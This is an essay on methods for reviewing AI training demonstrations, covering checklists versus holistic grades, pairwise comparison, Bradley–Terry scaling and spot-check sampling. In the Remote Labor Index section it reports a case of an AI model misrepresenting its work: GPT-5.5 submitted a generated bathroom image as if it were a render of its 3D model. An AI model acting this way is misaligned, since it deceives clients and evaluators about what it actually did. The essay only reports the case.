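The main objection to holistic grading is that markers can fault work on criteria the writer was never given. A writer whose letter is returned because it "lacks force", for example, can fairly object that nobody asked for force. Sadler sets out this objection at some length. In his account, people who know the criteria beforehand can shape their work to them, and a common template treats everyone alike, shows them how their results were reached, and protects them from a marker's private tastes. He also concedes that holistic grading has a poor record. Markers grow harsher or more lenient as they go, for example, and show bias over race and gender. He sees little reason to think that the smaller judgments in analytic grading avoid these problems, but he does not claim that the faults of preset criteria prove the case for holistic grading.

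Checklists may also provide less accountability than they appear to. If the marker chose the grade first and filled in the criteria to match, the completed form does not show her real reasons. Sadler adds that two markers often agree on the overall grade but disagree substantially on the separate criteria, so a writer could receive opposite advice from two people who think equally well of her letter.

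His own remedy is to teach people the grounds for a judgment by having them judge many examples and explain their verdicts. Graders already go through similar calibration, and a vendor could extend it to writers.

Vendors can also judge a piece of writing separately from its writer, which universities mostly cannot do because a student's grade applies to both the essay and the student. If a reviewer finds a fault that the guidance doesn't mention, the reviewer can keep the letter out of the training set, and the vendor can still pay the writer, leave her record alone and add the fault to the guidance. This removes most of the unfairness, provided that the reviewer writes down the fault.

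### Surgeons with and without a checklist

Medical schools have compared the two methods more directly than anyone working on AI training demonstrations seems to have. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates perform a task at each of a series of timed stations while an examiner watches. The examiner may tick off actions on a checklist, use a global rating scale to judge how well the candidate performed, or do both.

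In 1998, Regehr and colleagues reported on 53 surgical residents with one to six years of training. Each resident performed simulated operations on bench models at eight 15-minute stations. Two qualified surgeons marked every station. One completed a checklist for that operation and then a global rating scale, while the other used only the global scale.

| What the surgeon filled in | Reliability across stations |
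|---|---|
| Checklist | 0.79 |
| Global scale, after a checklist | 0.89 |
| Global scale alone | 0.85 |

Reliability here means how consistently the eight stations ranked the residents, not whether two surgeons agreed. If extra stations behaved like the existing ones, the checklist would need about 12 stations to reach the global scale's standalone reliability of 0.85, and about 17 to reach 0.89.

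Regehr and colleagues also tested validity by measuring how well the scores predicted a resident's level of training. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation, and adding the same surgeon's global ratings raised this to 71%. The two sets of global ratings together reached 73%, which was not significantly better than either set alone. Completing the checklist first therefore had not made a surgeon's global rating measurably more informative. The pattern was much the same when the researchers used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the operations' outcomes.

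Every marker was a surgeon, so differences in expertise can't explain the advantage of the global scale. The study doesn't show how well non-experts give overall ratings, so a vendor that hires general reviewers to grade legal letters should not assume they will do as well as the surgeons.

### Whether checklists miss growing expertise

A checklist might miss expertise because experts leave things out. An experienced doctor may reach the right diagnosis after four questions, while a student who asks all twenty on the list gets more ticks. A checklist could undervalue Response B in a similar way, since its writer knew that this letter needed more than 200 words.

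The claim in the title of *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) became close to received wisdom. A small earlier study of surgeons, *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents*, had supported it. Twenty residents took a test in a live format and again on bench models. Global ratings separated the levels of training in both formats, while checklists did so in neither. But a study with so few residents can easily miss a real difference, and the global result for the live format was almost exactly at the conventional 5% threshold for significance.

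Wood and Pugh (2019) re-examined the question because, they say, the belief rested mainly on a study with two psychiatry stations. They used scores from three sittings of a nine-station examination, 27 stations in all, taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Only one station had global ratings that rose with training while checklist scores did not. Both rose equally at 13 stations.

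Wood and Pugh conclude that checklists were as sensitive as rating scales at most stations. This undermines any general claim that checklists can't register expertise. However, 13 stations provide no positive evidence that checklists track expertise, so that evidence comes from about half the stations. Where neither score rises with training, the two methods are equal only because both failed to detect a difference in expertise or there was no difference to detect.

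Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015) made the broadest comparison in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*. They found 45 studies, covering 1,819 trainees, that used both instruments in simulated medical tasks, and pooled the results where they could.

| Pooled reliability | Global rating scale | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.78 | 0.81 |
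| Between stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Between items on the form | 0.92 | 0.66 |

Raters agreed with each other about equally well using either instrument. The global scales gave more consistent results from one station to the next, as in the surgical study, but Ilgen and colleagues point out a possible reason unrelated to holistic judgment. Nearly all the studies with several stations used one global scale throughout and a new checklist at each station, so the raters had more practice with the global scale. The last row is based on only six studies for global scales and four for checklists. High consistency between items isn't always a good sign, because a rater who likes a candidate and marks her up on everything will also produce it.

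In most of the studies, the two instruments distinguished trainees at different levels about equally well. When they differed, the global scale usually did better. The two scores correlated at 0.76, so they shared about 58% of their variation, but in 39 of the 45 studies the same person filled in both forms. A rater who has just ticked 18 of 19 items is unlikely to call the performance poor. The second surgeon in the 1998 study, who never saw a checklist, provides better evidence on this point than a larger number of studies without such a rater.

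Applying the review's results to writing is risky. Nearly all the tasks were technical, and Ilgen and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for cognitive ones. Many studies also deliberately mixed beginners with experienced trainees, which raises reliability. A vendor's screened writers would show a narrower range of skill.

The word "global" is also confusing, because the average global scale in the review had six items, against 19 for the average checklist. On the OSATS scale, which 13 of the studies used almost unchanged, the examiner grades seven components of operative skill from 1 to 5. Most of this research therefore compares many yes-or-no items with a few graded ones. It supports letting experts judge how well somebody did something, not only whether they did it. It gives much less support to a single number for the whole performance, as on the five-point scale for the landlord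 letters. An older study, *Validity and generalizability of global ratings in an objective structured clinical examination*, comes closer to testing that. Expert examiners gave foreign medical graduates one rating for their approach to the patient's problem and another for their attitude to the patient. The ratings were satisfactorily consistent and correlated with total test scores, though the same examiners had also completed a detailed checklist.

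### Checklists that experts would recognise

Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, defend checklists by objecting that critics attack an outdated version. They complain that much of the literature, including the 2015 review, assumes a checklist can contain only items that an examiner marks as done or not done. Modern checklists can focus on the essential features of a task, give some items more weight, and group small actions into one item with three levels. For a letter, "states the amount", "gives a date" and "says what happens next" could become one item, "makes a clear demand", which the reviewer marks as missing, adequate or good.

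Some evidence suggests that checklists work better with fewer, better-chosen items. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, cite earlier research on physical examinations in which lists of items that helped tell competing diagnoses apart gave more generalizable scores than lists of everything a thorough doctor might do. With careful design and trained raters, checklists and global ratings can give similar results. *A comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating of simulated paediatric emergencies* found that both performed similarly, with reliability between raters above 0.9.

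Somebody still has to choose the items on a checklist. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* notes that doctors who write checklists often disagree about what to include and how much each item should count. A checklist moves the subjective judgment from the reviewer to the person who writes the list, who makes it once, before seeing any of the work.

Homer and colleagues measured how much the weights matter by rescoring performances from the University of Leeds's final examination for medical students with simpler weights. At each of 13 stations, an examiner had scored a list of usually about 13 items and given a global grade from 0 to 4. Eight candidates, or 3.0%, got a different result under the simpler weights. Five met the standard only under the simpler weights, and three only under the original ones. If borderline candidates are about a tenth of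 the total, as the researchers assume, the change affected roughly 30% of them.

The original weights, which experts had chosen, also gave scores that matched the global grades more closely. Homer and colleagues treat this as evidence that the weights improve validity, but it is weak evidence because the same examiner gave both marks at each station. The closer match could equally mean that good weights bring a checklist closer to the examiner's overall opinion, which she could have given without a list.

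### Adding up by formula

A checklist divides a judgment into parts and combines them by a fixed rule. That rule might be useful even if yes-or-no scoring of the parts isn't. For example, experts could grade a letter's demand, evidence and tone from 1 to 5, and a formula could combine the grades.

Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgment since the 1950s, usually on predictions they could check later. Sadler reports that formulas did as well as the experts or better in some settings, while the experts consistently did better in others. Replacing a formula's fitted weights with equal or even random ones sometimes made little difference, which suggests that much of a formula's advantage comes from consistency. A grader might forgive a missing deadline on Monday and reject a letter for it on Friday, but a formula always gives the same ratings the same total.

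This is consistent with the Leeds results. Changing the weights there left 97% of decisions unchanged, but it still mattered to people near the pass mark. Weights matter in the same way to a customer who accepts or rejects each demonstration, and a vendor with many middling writers will have many demonstrations near the cutoff.

Sadler gives three reasons for not applying the prediction research to grading. Criteria such as coherence are not measured quantities like blood pressure. Teachers choose the criteria and weights themselves. And no later event shows whether an essay deserved its grade, so people can check the formula only against more opinions.

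The last reason is the most important, and it is weaker for demonstrations than for essays. Nobody will send the landlord letter, but a developer can train one model on demonstrations that graders chose by overall impression and another on demonstrations that a formula chose, then compare the models' letters. This test compares batches rather than single letters, and people would still have to judge the models' output, but it could show whether a formula chooses better than graders do. Until somebody runs it, the advantage of formulas is unproven, though it is a serious possibility that holistic graders can't dismiss. A project that already collects separate ratings can compute a total with little extra work and see where it differs from the overall grade.

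Results from automated grading would not show whether a checklist helps a human reviewer judge another person's letter better. A checklist may help a language model that grades replies, like the one in ProactBench, for reasons that don't apply to people. Software can work through forty items on every reply without getting bored, and a developer can feed its scores straight into training.

### A short gate, then a grade

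The evidence favours a mixed design. A reviewer first checks each demonstration against a few hard failures, which no other merit can excuse. If it passes, graders give it a holistic grade. For formal letters, the gate might be:

- The response follows every explicit instruction from the user.
- It contains no invented fact, law or source.
- It falls into no forbidden category.
- It is complete.

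Both landlord letters pass the gate, and the graders then reject Response A and accept Response B, as before. The customer's preference for 200 words becomes part of the guidance, so graders can weigh it against what the letter needs. If the tenant had set the limit himself, Response B would fail at the gate. A version that cited an invented Act of Parliament would also fail, although the reviewer could cut the citation and send the letter on for grading.

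The gate has to be short because a response must pass every item, so each added item is another chance to reject a good response. If each item wrongly fails a good response 2% of the time, and these errors are independent, a gate of five items would wrongly reject about 10% of good responses, and a gate of 20 items, the length of many medical checklists, would wrongly reject about 33%. A longer gate also catches more bad responses, but if the first few items cover the serious failures, the later ones will mostly catch faults that a grader would have noticed anyway.

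"Follows every explicit instruction" is the item most likely to cause problems. A reviewer who dislikes Response A could fail it because a letter without a demand isn't what the tenant asked for. She may be right about the letter, but she has recorded a grade as a check, much like the markers who adjusted their criterion scores. To discourage this, the project can require her to quote both the instruction and the passage that breaks it. If she can't, the letter goes to the graders.

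Disagreement between the gate and the grades can show where either needs work. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, used gaps between the two kinds of score to find faulty examination stations. A vendor could do something similar by sending a sample of letters that failed the gate to graders who don't know they failed. If many get a 5, some item is too strict. If many letters pass the gate and then get a 2 for the same reason, the guidance probably needs a new line. This would make Sadler's two tests a routine check.

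The evidence supports only parts of the design, and all of it comes from medicine. The surgeons' overall ratings were no less informative when they had filled in a checklist first, so a gate probably won't spoil the grade that follows, at least when the grader is an expert. A vendor worried about this can have different people do the two jobs. The Leeds examination shows that hundreds of examiners can record both kinds of judgment at once, but it uses them the other way round, with item scores deciding whether a candidate passes and global grades helping to set the pass mark. None of these studies tested a short gate of hard failures followed by a single overall grade, or involved written demonstrations.

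A vendor could test the whole design on a few hundred demonstrations. It would review each one by full checklist, by holistic grade alone, and by gate and grade, with different reviewers for each method. Experts who did not know the verdicts would then read the demonstrations on which the methods disagreed and say which they would want a model to imitate.

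## Comparing a demonstration with a second writer's version

Whether a reviewer uses a gate, a grade or both, she judges each letter against a standard in her head, which anchors only partly keep steady. In second-writer comparison, somebody else independently answers the same prompt, so she has two letters to the same landlord to compare. This makes her job easier because she only has to decide which one the tenant should send. Her severity also matters much less, because it affects both letters equally.

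### Making and judging a pair

The second writer receives the same prompt and guidance as the first but doesn't see the first writer's response. If he saw it, he would probably keep its plan and improve its sentences, and nobody would learn much about whether the plan was good. A coordinator removes names and comments from both responses and gives them the same layout. Software randomly chooses which response appears on the left, in case reviewers favour one side. At least two reviewers, working separately, then read both responses, choose one and write down their reasons. An editor keeps the better response or merges the two.

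Merging two demonstrations is risky because their parts may conflict. If an editor added Response A's warm ending to Response B's demand, the tenant would set a fourteen-day deadline and then hope for a solution soon, which weakens the deadline. The merged letter would also be a new demonstration that no judge has read, so someone would have to review it.

Judges may recognise a writer's work even without a name on it. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had experienced professionals compare AI models' work with another professional's, with the labels removed. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues warn that the graders may still have guessed which was which, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok's answers occasionally included its own name. Judges at a small vendor may know a colleague's habits just as well.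 The vendor can reduce the problem by choosing judges who don't normally read those writers' work. Length and polish can also sway judges, as they do people who grade one response at a time.

### What a choice between two letters can mean

Judges might choose Response B because the other letter is useless, or because both letters are good and B is slightly better. Their choice looks the same in both cases, so they should also record on the form whether the tenant could use each letter as it stands.

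In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost to the human professional and asked other experts to rate the losing work. The experts rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time and better than the human version 23% of the time. Most often, they rated it acceptable but weaker. The proportions may differ for human writers' losing versions, but a vendor that treated every loss as a defect would probably throw away a lot of usable writing.

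Suppose the second writer produces Response C, a 190-word letter that thanks the landlord for a pleasant tenancy, mentions the photographs and asks for the £900 by a date two weeks away, without threatening a claim. The judges then compare Responses B and C, two good letters that differ in tone. If the judges split two to one, the project can keep both letters rather than let the majority decide which tone the model learns.

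Comparing Response A with Response C exposes a defect in Response A. A judge who read only the letter in Response A might not notice that it asks for nothing, but after seeing a date and a sum in Response C, she will probably look for them in Response A. The comparison also helps her write her reasons, because she can quote the sentence in Response C that has no counterpart in Response A.

Comparing two versions won't reveal a mistake that both writers make. If both letters give the same wrong court fee, the judges will pick the better-written one and the wrong fee will go into the training set. Suppose each writer gets the fee wrong on 10% of prompts. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of prompts. If four-fifths of each writer's errors come from an out-of-date web page that both consult, both are wrong on about 8%. The winning letter therefore still needs a fact check.

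Sometimes two versions differ because the prompt leaves out a fact. The tenant doesn't say whether he has already asked for his money. One writer may assume that he hasn't and write a friendly first request, while another assumes that the landlord has ignored two e-mails and writes a final warning. Judges who argue about the tone are then really disagreeing about what happened before the letter, and choosing a winner won't settle that. The coordinator can add the missing fact and ask for new versions, or accept a response that states its assumption. Reviewers can miss such gaps even when they are careful. At least three people reviewed every GDPval task, but the expert graders still rated about 8% of the tasks underspecified.

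### How survey teams reconcile two translations

Survey researchers also work with texts that have no single correct version. An international survey must ask the same question in many languages, and each language allows several reasonable translations. Many teams use a method called TRAPD, which stands for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. In parallel translation, two translators draft versions independently. They then go through the drafts with a reviewer, question by question, and the group keeps one wording, combines the two or writes a new one. An adjudicator settles any remaining disagreements. The team tests the result on people like the intended respondents and records its decisions.

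At the meeting, writers can give information that blind judges never receive. A translator might explain that the obvious word for "household" excludes lodgers in her language. The writer of Response C could explain that she left out the threat of a claim because the tenant may need a reference. But writers tend to defend their own drafts, and one may win because of seniority or confidence rather than the quality of the draft. A vendor could collect blind verdicts first and hold meetings only for pairs on which the judges disagree.

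Translators can check both drafts against the original question, but reviewers comparing two letters to a landlord have only the prompt and some guidance. Thousands of people may answer one translated question, so it can be worth an hour of several people's time. A meeting about each demonstration would be hard to justify, because a training set contains thousands of them. Pretesting may be the most useful step to borrow. A vendor could show a sample of letters to someone who has managed rented flats and ask what she would do on receiving each one.

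### From choices to a scale

In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to turn choices into measurements. He supposed that an item's apparent quality varies from one judgment to the next around a fixed average, and that a judge picks whichever item seems better at that moment. When two items' averages are close, each item wins some of the time. The further apart the averages are, the more often the better item wins, so its share of wins indicates the size of the gap.

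Thurstone used the normal curve for this variation. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 uses a logistic curve instead, which gives a simpler formula. If qᵢ and qⱼ are the qualities of items i and j, then:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(qᵢ − qⱼ)))

Two items of equal quality each win half the time. A quality lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Leads add up, so if Response B leads Response C by 1 and Response C leads Response A by 1, the model predicts that Response B would beat Response A 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Software estimates the qualities by finding the values that make the observed choices most probable.

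AI developers use the same formula to train reward models, which score responses automatically. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues started from a loss of −log σ(r_c − r_r), where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and σ is the logistic function. Training lowers this loss by raising r_c relative to r_r.

The formula uses only differences in quality, so adding 5 to every item's quality changes none of the probabilities. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish the best of a bad batch from the best of a good one. A project that needs a pass mark has to put anchors among the items. A letter could then pass if its estimated quality is at least that of an anchor at level 4.

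The model also places every item on a single scale of quality. If half the judges want firmness and half want tact, Responses B and C may each win half of their comparisons with each other and receive the same estimated quality, just as they would if the judges could hardly tell them apart. The judges' written reasons would show that they saw the difference clearly but disagreed about its value.

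Examiners apply these ideas to essays under the name comparative judgment. Judges compare pairs of essays on the same question, and each essay appears in several pairs. Researchers have often reported high reliability, but achieving it takes many comparisons. Even if the quality of the other essays is known, an essay's estimated quality has a typical error of at least about 2/√n after n comparisons. If the essays' true qualities have a standard deviation of 1, reliability is at most about 1 / (1 + 4/n), which is 0.71 after 10 comparisons per essay and 0.90 after 36.

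Software can save some of this work by pairing essays whose current estimates are close, because a contest with an obvious winner provides little information. Critics object that this adaptive pairing inflates the software's estimate of reliability. Suppose judges compare eight equally good essays by tossing coins. Four essays win in the first round, and in the second the software pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. Every result that connects the two groups still favours the first-round winners, so the model estimates a wide gap between the groups even though they differ only by chance. Under random pairing, roughly half the second-round contests would set a winner against a loser, and the loser would win about half of those. Later rounds can correct some of the false gap, but a safer test of reliability is to have two separate groups of judges rank the same essays and see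 how well the rankings match.

A demonstration project can rarely use the full method on its responses. Most prompts would have only two versions, and it makes little sense to compare responses to different prompts, such as a letter to a landlord and a poem about the moon. Writers are easier to place on a scale because each can be compared with many others.

### What twenty pairs show about a writer

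Suppose a writer wins 14 of 20 comparisons with one colleague. This is weak evidence for promoting her. If the two were equally good and each comparison were a fair coin toss, one or the other would win at least 14 about 11.5% of the time (a two-sided p-value of about 0.12). The exact 95% confidence interval for her true win rate is 46% to 88%.

The more writers a vendor evaluates, the more likely it is to draw a wrong conclusion about at least one of them. Among 100 equally good writers with 20 comparisons each, about six would win 14 or more by luck, and about six others would lose 14 or more. A vendor that rewarded the first group and dismissed the second would be basing both decisions on chance.

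Reliable conclusions require many more prompts. A vendor that tests at the usual 5% level and wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference needs about 47 pairs if the writer's true win rate is 70%, and about 194 if it is 60%. Asking five judges about each of 20 pairs would make those 20 verdicts more reliable, but it wouldn't provide as much evidence as 100 different prompts.

A writer's win rate also depends on the opponent. If the colleague loses 70% of her comparisons with an average writer, then under the Bradley–Terry model, a writer who beats her 70% of the time is only average. A vendor can account for this by rotating opponents and estimating all the writers' quality together.

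The judges' reasons may be useful much sooner than the count of wins and losses. If four of the writer's six losses happened because she invented a fact, her reviewer should speak to her now, whatever the p-value.

### A model as the second writer

A second human-written version costs money, so a developer may ask a model for one instead. Touvron and colleagues did this in 2023 to check the data for Llama 2. They compared the human responses in 180 examples with samples from their fine-tuned model, and were surprised that the samples were often competitive. They concluded that they could shift effort from writing demonstrations to collecting preferences between model responses. They also saw that models performed markedly differently depending on which vendor or annotation platform supplied the data.

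Touvron and colleagues don't report how many of the 180 comparisons the model won, or whether the readers knew which version the model wrote. "Competitive" could mean that the model wrote well or that many of the demonstrations were mediocre. If the wins were split evenly, the margin of error for 180 pairs would be about seven percentage points in either direction.

A model that has trained on a demonstration is a poor second writer for the same prompt, since it may reproduce what it learned from that demonstration, including the mistakes. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, avoid this by training two models on different data. Their method tries to improve a set of unreliable demonstrations, and each round has six steps:

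1. Divide the demonstrations into two equal halves.
2. Fine-tune one model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it did not train on.
4. Ask a judge to choose between the existing demonstration and the model's version.
5. Where the judge prefers the model's version, replace the demonstration, up to a fixed share of the dataset. If too many qualify, start with the choices in which the judge was most confident.
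6. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the whole updated dataset.

Ye and colleagues tried this with people on 1,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. They told online workers to spend one to two minutes writing each demonstration and not to look anything up. The workers who compared the versions had 30 seconds to a minute per pair. In both rounds, they chose the model's version with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of the questions. The method could replace at most 10% of the dataset per round.

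Some of the replacements were clearly right. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method, described an unmapped forest in nature. A judge chose the model's explanation of the method instead. But judges were more confident overall when they preferred the human demonstration, and they picked fewer model versions in the second round.

Ye and colleagues compared this use of judges' time with direct preference optimization (DPO), which leaves the demonstrations unchanged and trains the model on the judges' preferences. DPO raises the probability of a chosen response relative to a rejected one, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Each method received 1,000 human comparisons per round for two rounds, and refining the demonstrations improved the model more. With DPO, the model improved slowly under a strong penalty and levelled off early under a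 weak one. They suspect that a weak penalty lets the model learn the judges' errors, while a strong one prevents it from correcting what it learned from bad demonstrations.

The researchers had found a similar pattern in simulations, where small models stood in for unreliable writers and judges. On school mathematics problems, a model reached 37.9% accuracy after four rounds of refinement and 34.1% after four rounds of DPO. Even an unreliable judge was better than none, since performance declined on every task they simulated when they replaced demonstrations with model versions without consulting a judge.

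The human study shows that a large model can sometimes improve on writing done in two minutes without sources, but not that it would beat the trained linguists who wrote for PLLuM, or a housing adviser with half an hour to spend on the landlord letter. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure may not produce the same errors as a task that is too hard for the writer. They also used GPT-4o, another language model, to score the final models, so some of the measured improvement could reflect its preference for text that resembles a model's.

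Splitting the data doesn't remove errors that appear in both halves. If most of the letters in each half resemble Response A, both models will learn to write letters that make no demand, and the judge will have to choose between two such letters. A project that uses this method should also record which demonstrations came from a model. Writers who submit model text as their own create a different problem, because in that case nobody has arranged an independent comparison.

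### Experts who compare finished work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two tests from 2025, report how much people agree when they compare substantial pieces of work. Both evaluate models against a professional's work, so their results don't directly measure how well a comparison identifies good writers.

Human graders in GDPval compared work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between graders, with half credit when one grader chose a winner and the other called a tie. Random verdicts would score 50% if nobody called ties and about 56% if graders used all three verdicts equally often, so agreement corrected for chance is roughly 0.34 to 0.42. The InstructGPT contractors, who compared much shorter texts, reached about 0.45. More expertise and reading time don't seem to guarantee closer agreement,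 although the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work the graders could most easily tell apart from a professional's.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, describe a test built from 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. They first tried a detailed rubric for each project but often found the rubrics insufficient, because work, particularly in design, could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. Sadler's second test checks for this failure.

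A client-acceptance standard replaced the rubrics. An evaluator reads the brief, compares the AI's work with the freelancer's, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned job. To pass, the AI's work must also satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's does. Three evaluators decide independently, each writing a justification, and the majority verdict is final. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average.

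A vendor could likewise ask whether a reasonable tenant who had paid for the landlord letter would accept it. The answer gives a pass or a fail, which a preference alone does not. Mazeika and colleagues could treat the freelancer's work as a sound reference, but a vendor reviewing demonstrations is unsure of the human work itself, so it would need a reference letter that had already passed a separate review.

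The evaluators' 94.4% agreement on acceptance verdicts is close to what chance would produce, because even the best AI system passed on only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each rejected a random 97% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Comparisons between two AI versions, where evaluators could also call a tie, are more informative. Evaluators agreed on 56.9% of these, against about 33% by chance, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of roughly 0.35. They preferred opposite versions only 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were about whether a difference was large enough to count.

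Mazeika and colleagues turned these comparisons into Elo scores, a form of the Bradley–Terry scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. They fixed the human score at 1,000, and the best system, Manus, scored 509. That gap implies Manus would match or beat the freelancer about 5.6% of the time, more than double the 2.5% from direct verdicts. A scale fitted to many comparisons can rank the competitors sensibly and still give the wrong odds for a particular pair.

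The models have since improved. In July 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the best acceptance rate as 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* now both give 15.8%. If evaluators each accepted 15.8% of projects at random, they would agree only about 73% of the time, so a new agreement figure would be much more informative than the old one of 94.4%, which the leaderboard still shows. Mazeika and colleagues had expected agreement to fall as the AI work became more complex, and suggested more experienced evaluators and longer reading times as remedies.

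The Center for AI Safety also tested an automated judge, which it had tuned on older models. On two newer models, the automated judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8% of the work, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. Yet it ranked the models in nearly the same order as people, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a bathroom made with an image generator instead of a true render of its crude 3D model. A judge had to open the 3D file to find the problem.

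## Spot checks by experts

Demonstrations can contain faults that only an expert would notice, and a vendor can rarely afford to have an expert read every response. It can instead pay for a spot check, in which an expert closely reviews a sample and the vendor uses the results to infer the quality of the whole batch.

### What an expert notices

A general reviewer would find Response B clear and firm, but a housing adviser would notice that the letter doesn't mention a deposit protection scheme. In England, landlords must generally protect a tenant's deposit through a government-approved scheme, and these schemes settle disputes free of charge. Mentioning the scheme would put more pressure on the landlord and give the tenant a cheaper next step than court. A fact check wouldn't reveal the omission, because nothing in the letter is false.

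Software offers some evidence of how much practitioners can add. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 code changes by AI models from 2024 and 2025. Maintainers decide which changes go into an open-source project. Most of the changes had passed automated tests, which work much like a checklist. After adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency, METR estimated that about half of the changes that passed weren't good enough to merge. Some didn't solve the problem, while others broke code elsewhere or ignored the project's conventions. The models had only one attempt and got no feedback, so METR doesn't treat this result as a limit on what they can do.

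METR's maintainers qualified as experts because they already did this job on the same projects. A vendor usually has to rely on credentials or tests to identify experts. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on the work of junior financial auditors. Licensed accountants prepared or reviewed its reference answers, and an auditor with more than ten years' experience then settled disagreements.

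In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) describe how they built GAMUT, Meta's benchmark of whether long answers include the facts they should. Annotators had to score 95% on tasks with known answers before reviewing its questions, and those who worked on its rubrics had to score 90% on a quiz about the guidelines. A general pool of annotators could not improve the rubrics that a language model had drafted, so a small in-house team revised them. Chen and colleagues explain that the work required both knowledge of the subject and fluency with the rubric format.

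A housing adviser who reviews demonstrations needs to know what makes a good one as well as what the law says. A solicitor may prefer a letter full of statutory references that no tenant would want to send. The vendor can test for this by having the expert review a few letters and explain her verdicts. Experts should also have access to sources and be able to answer "I can't tell", since Huang and colleagues found that auditors couldn't always tell whether a simulated company's figures were realistic without consulting real records.

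### Running the check

Suppose a vendor is about to deliver 2,000 formal letters. Before anyone reads them, the vendor and customer define a defect, meaning a fault serious enough that the demonstration should not be used as it stands. An invented Act of Parliament is clearly a defect, and a slightly stiff greeting isn't. Leaving out the deposit scheme is harder to classify. If the customer doesn't decide whether it counts, each expert will decide separately, and their defect counts won't be comparable.

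Software then draws a random sample from the finished batch, so that writers can't know which letters the expert will read. It should sample from all the letters instead of first choosing a few writers. Suppose 20 writers produced 100 letters each, and one of them invented a law in every letter, for a defect rate of 5%. A random sample of 60 letters will contain about three of his. If the vendor saves effort by choosing six writers at random and reading ten letters from each, there is a 70% chance that it will miss him and find no defects.

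The expert reads the prompt, the guidance and the response without seeing any earlier grade. The audit in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* followed a similar order. Five engineers examined each suspect task and formed their own judgments before seeing an automated analysis of it. They then assigned a label and a severity rating based on concrete evidence, and escalated disagreements and doubtful cases. For a letter, the evidence would be a quotation from the response or a note of what is missing, with the source that shows why it matters.

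The vendor then accepts the batch, widens the sample or returns the batch for a full review, according to a rule it set beforehand. Returning the batch has to involve more than correcting the letters the expert read. An accepted batch can still contain defective letters. If 2% of the 2,000 letters are defective, a sample of 59 will probably contain only one or two of the 40 bad letters, and the rest will go to the customer if the batch is accepted.

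### How many clean checks are enough

If a fraction p of a large batch is defective, one random check finds no defect with probability 1 − p, and n checks find none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a defect rate of p or more at confidence level C, the vendor needs enough clean checks to bring this probability down to 1 − C:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

The formula gives n = 58.4 for a 5% defect rate and 95% confidence, so the vendor needs 59 clean checks. The trade publication Quality Digest calls this formula the success run theorem, and notes that 22 clean checks give 90% confidence that at least 90% of a batch conforms. At 95% confidence, ruling out a 2% defect rate takes 149 clean checks, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

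The 95% means that a batch with a defect rate of at least 5% would produce 59 clean checks less than 5% of the time. It is not the chance that the batch is good. If a vendor's batches are usually bad, most of those that pass may still be bad batches that passed by chance.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the batch, unless the sample is a large part of it. For a batch of 200 letters, 51 clean checks are enough to rule out ten or more defective ones, only eight fewer than the 59 the formula gives. A batch of 20,000 needs the same 59 checks as a batch of 2,000, so spot checks suit large batches.

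### The vendor's risk and the customer's

Requiring a sample with no defects protects the customer, but it means the vendor can have acceptable batches rejected. A batch with 1% defects, which the customer might gladly accept, has a 45% chance of being rejected because at least one defect turns up in 59 checks.

Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling to decide from a sample whether to accept a batch. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a plan with two numbers, the sample size n and the acceptance number c, which is the most defects the sample may contain for the batch to pass. The probability of passing a batch with defect rate p is the sum, for k from 0 to c, of C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For demonstrations, the vendor bears the producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting a good batch, and the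 customer bears the consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a bad one.

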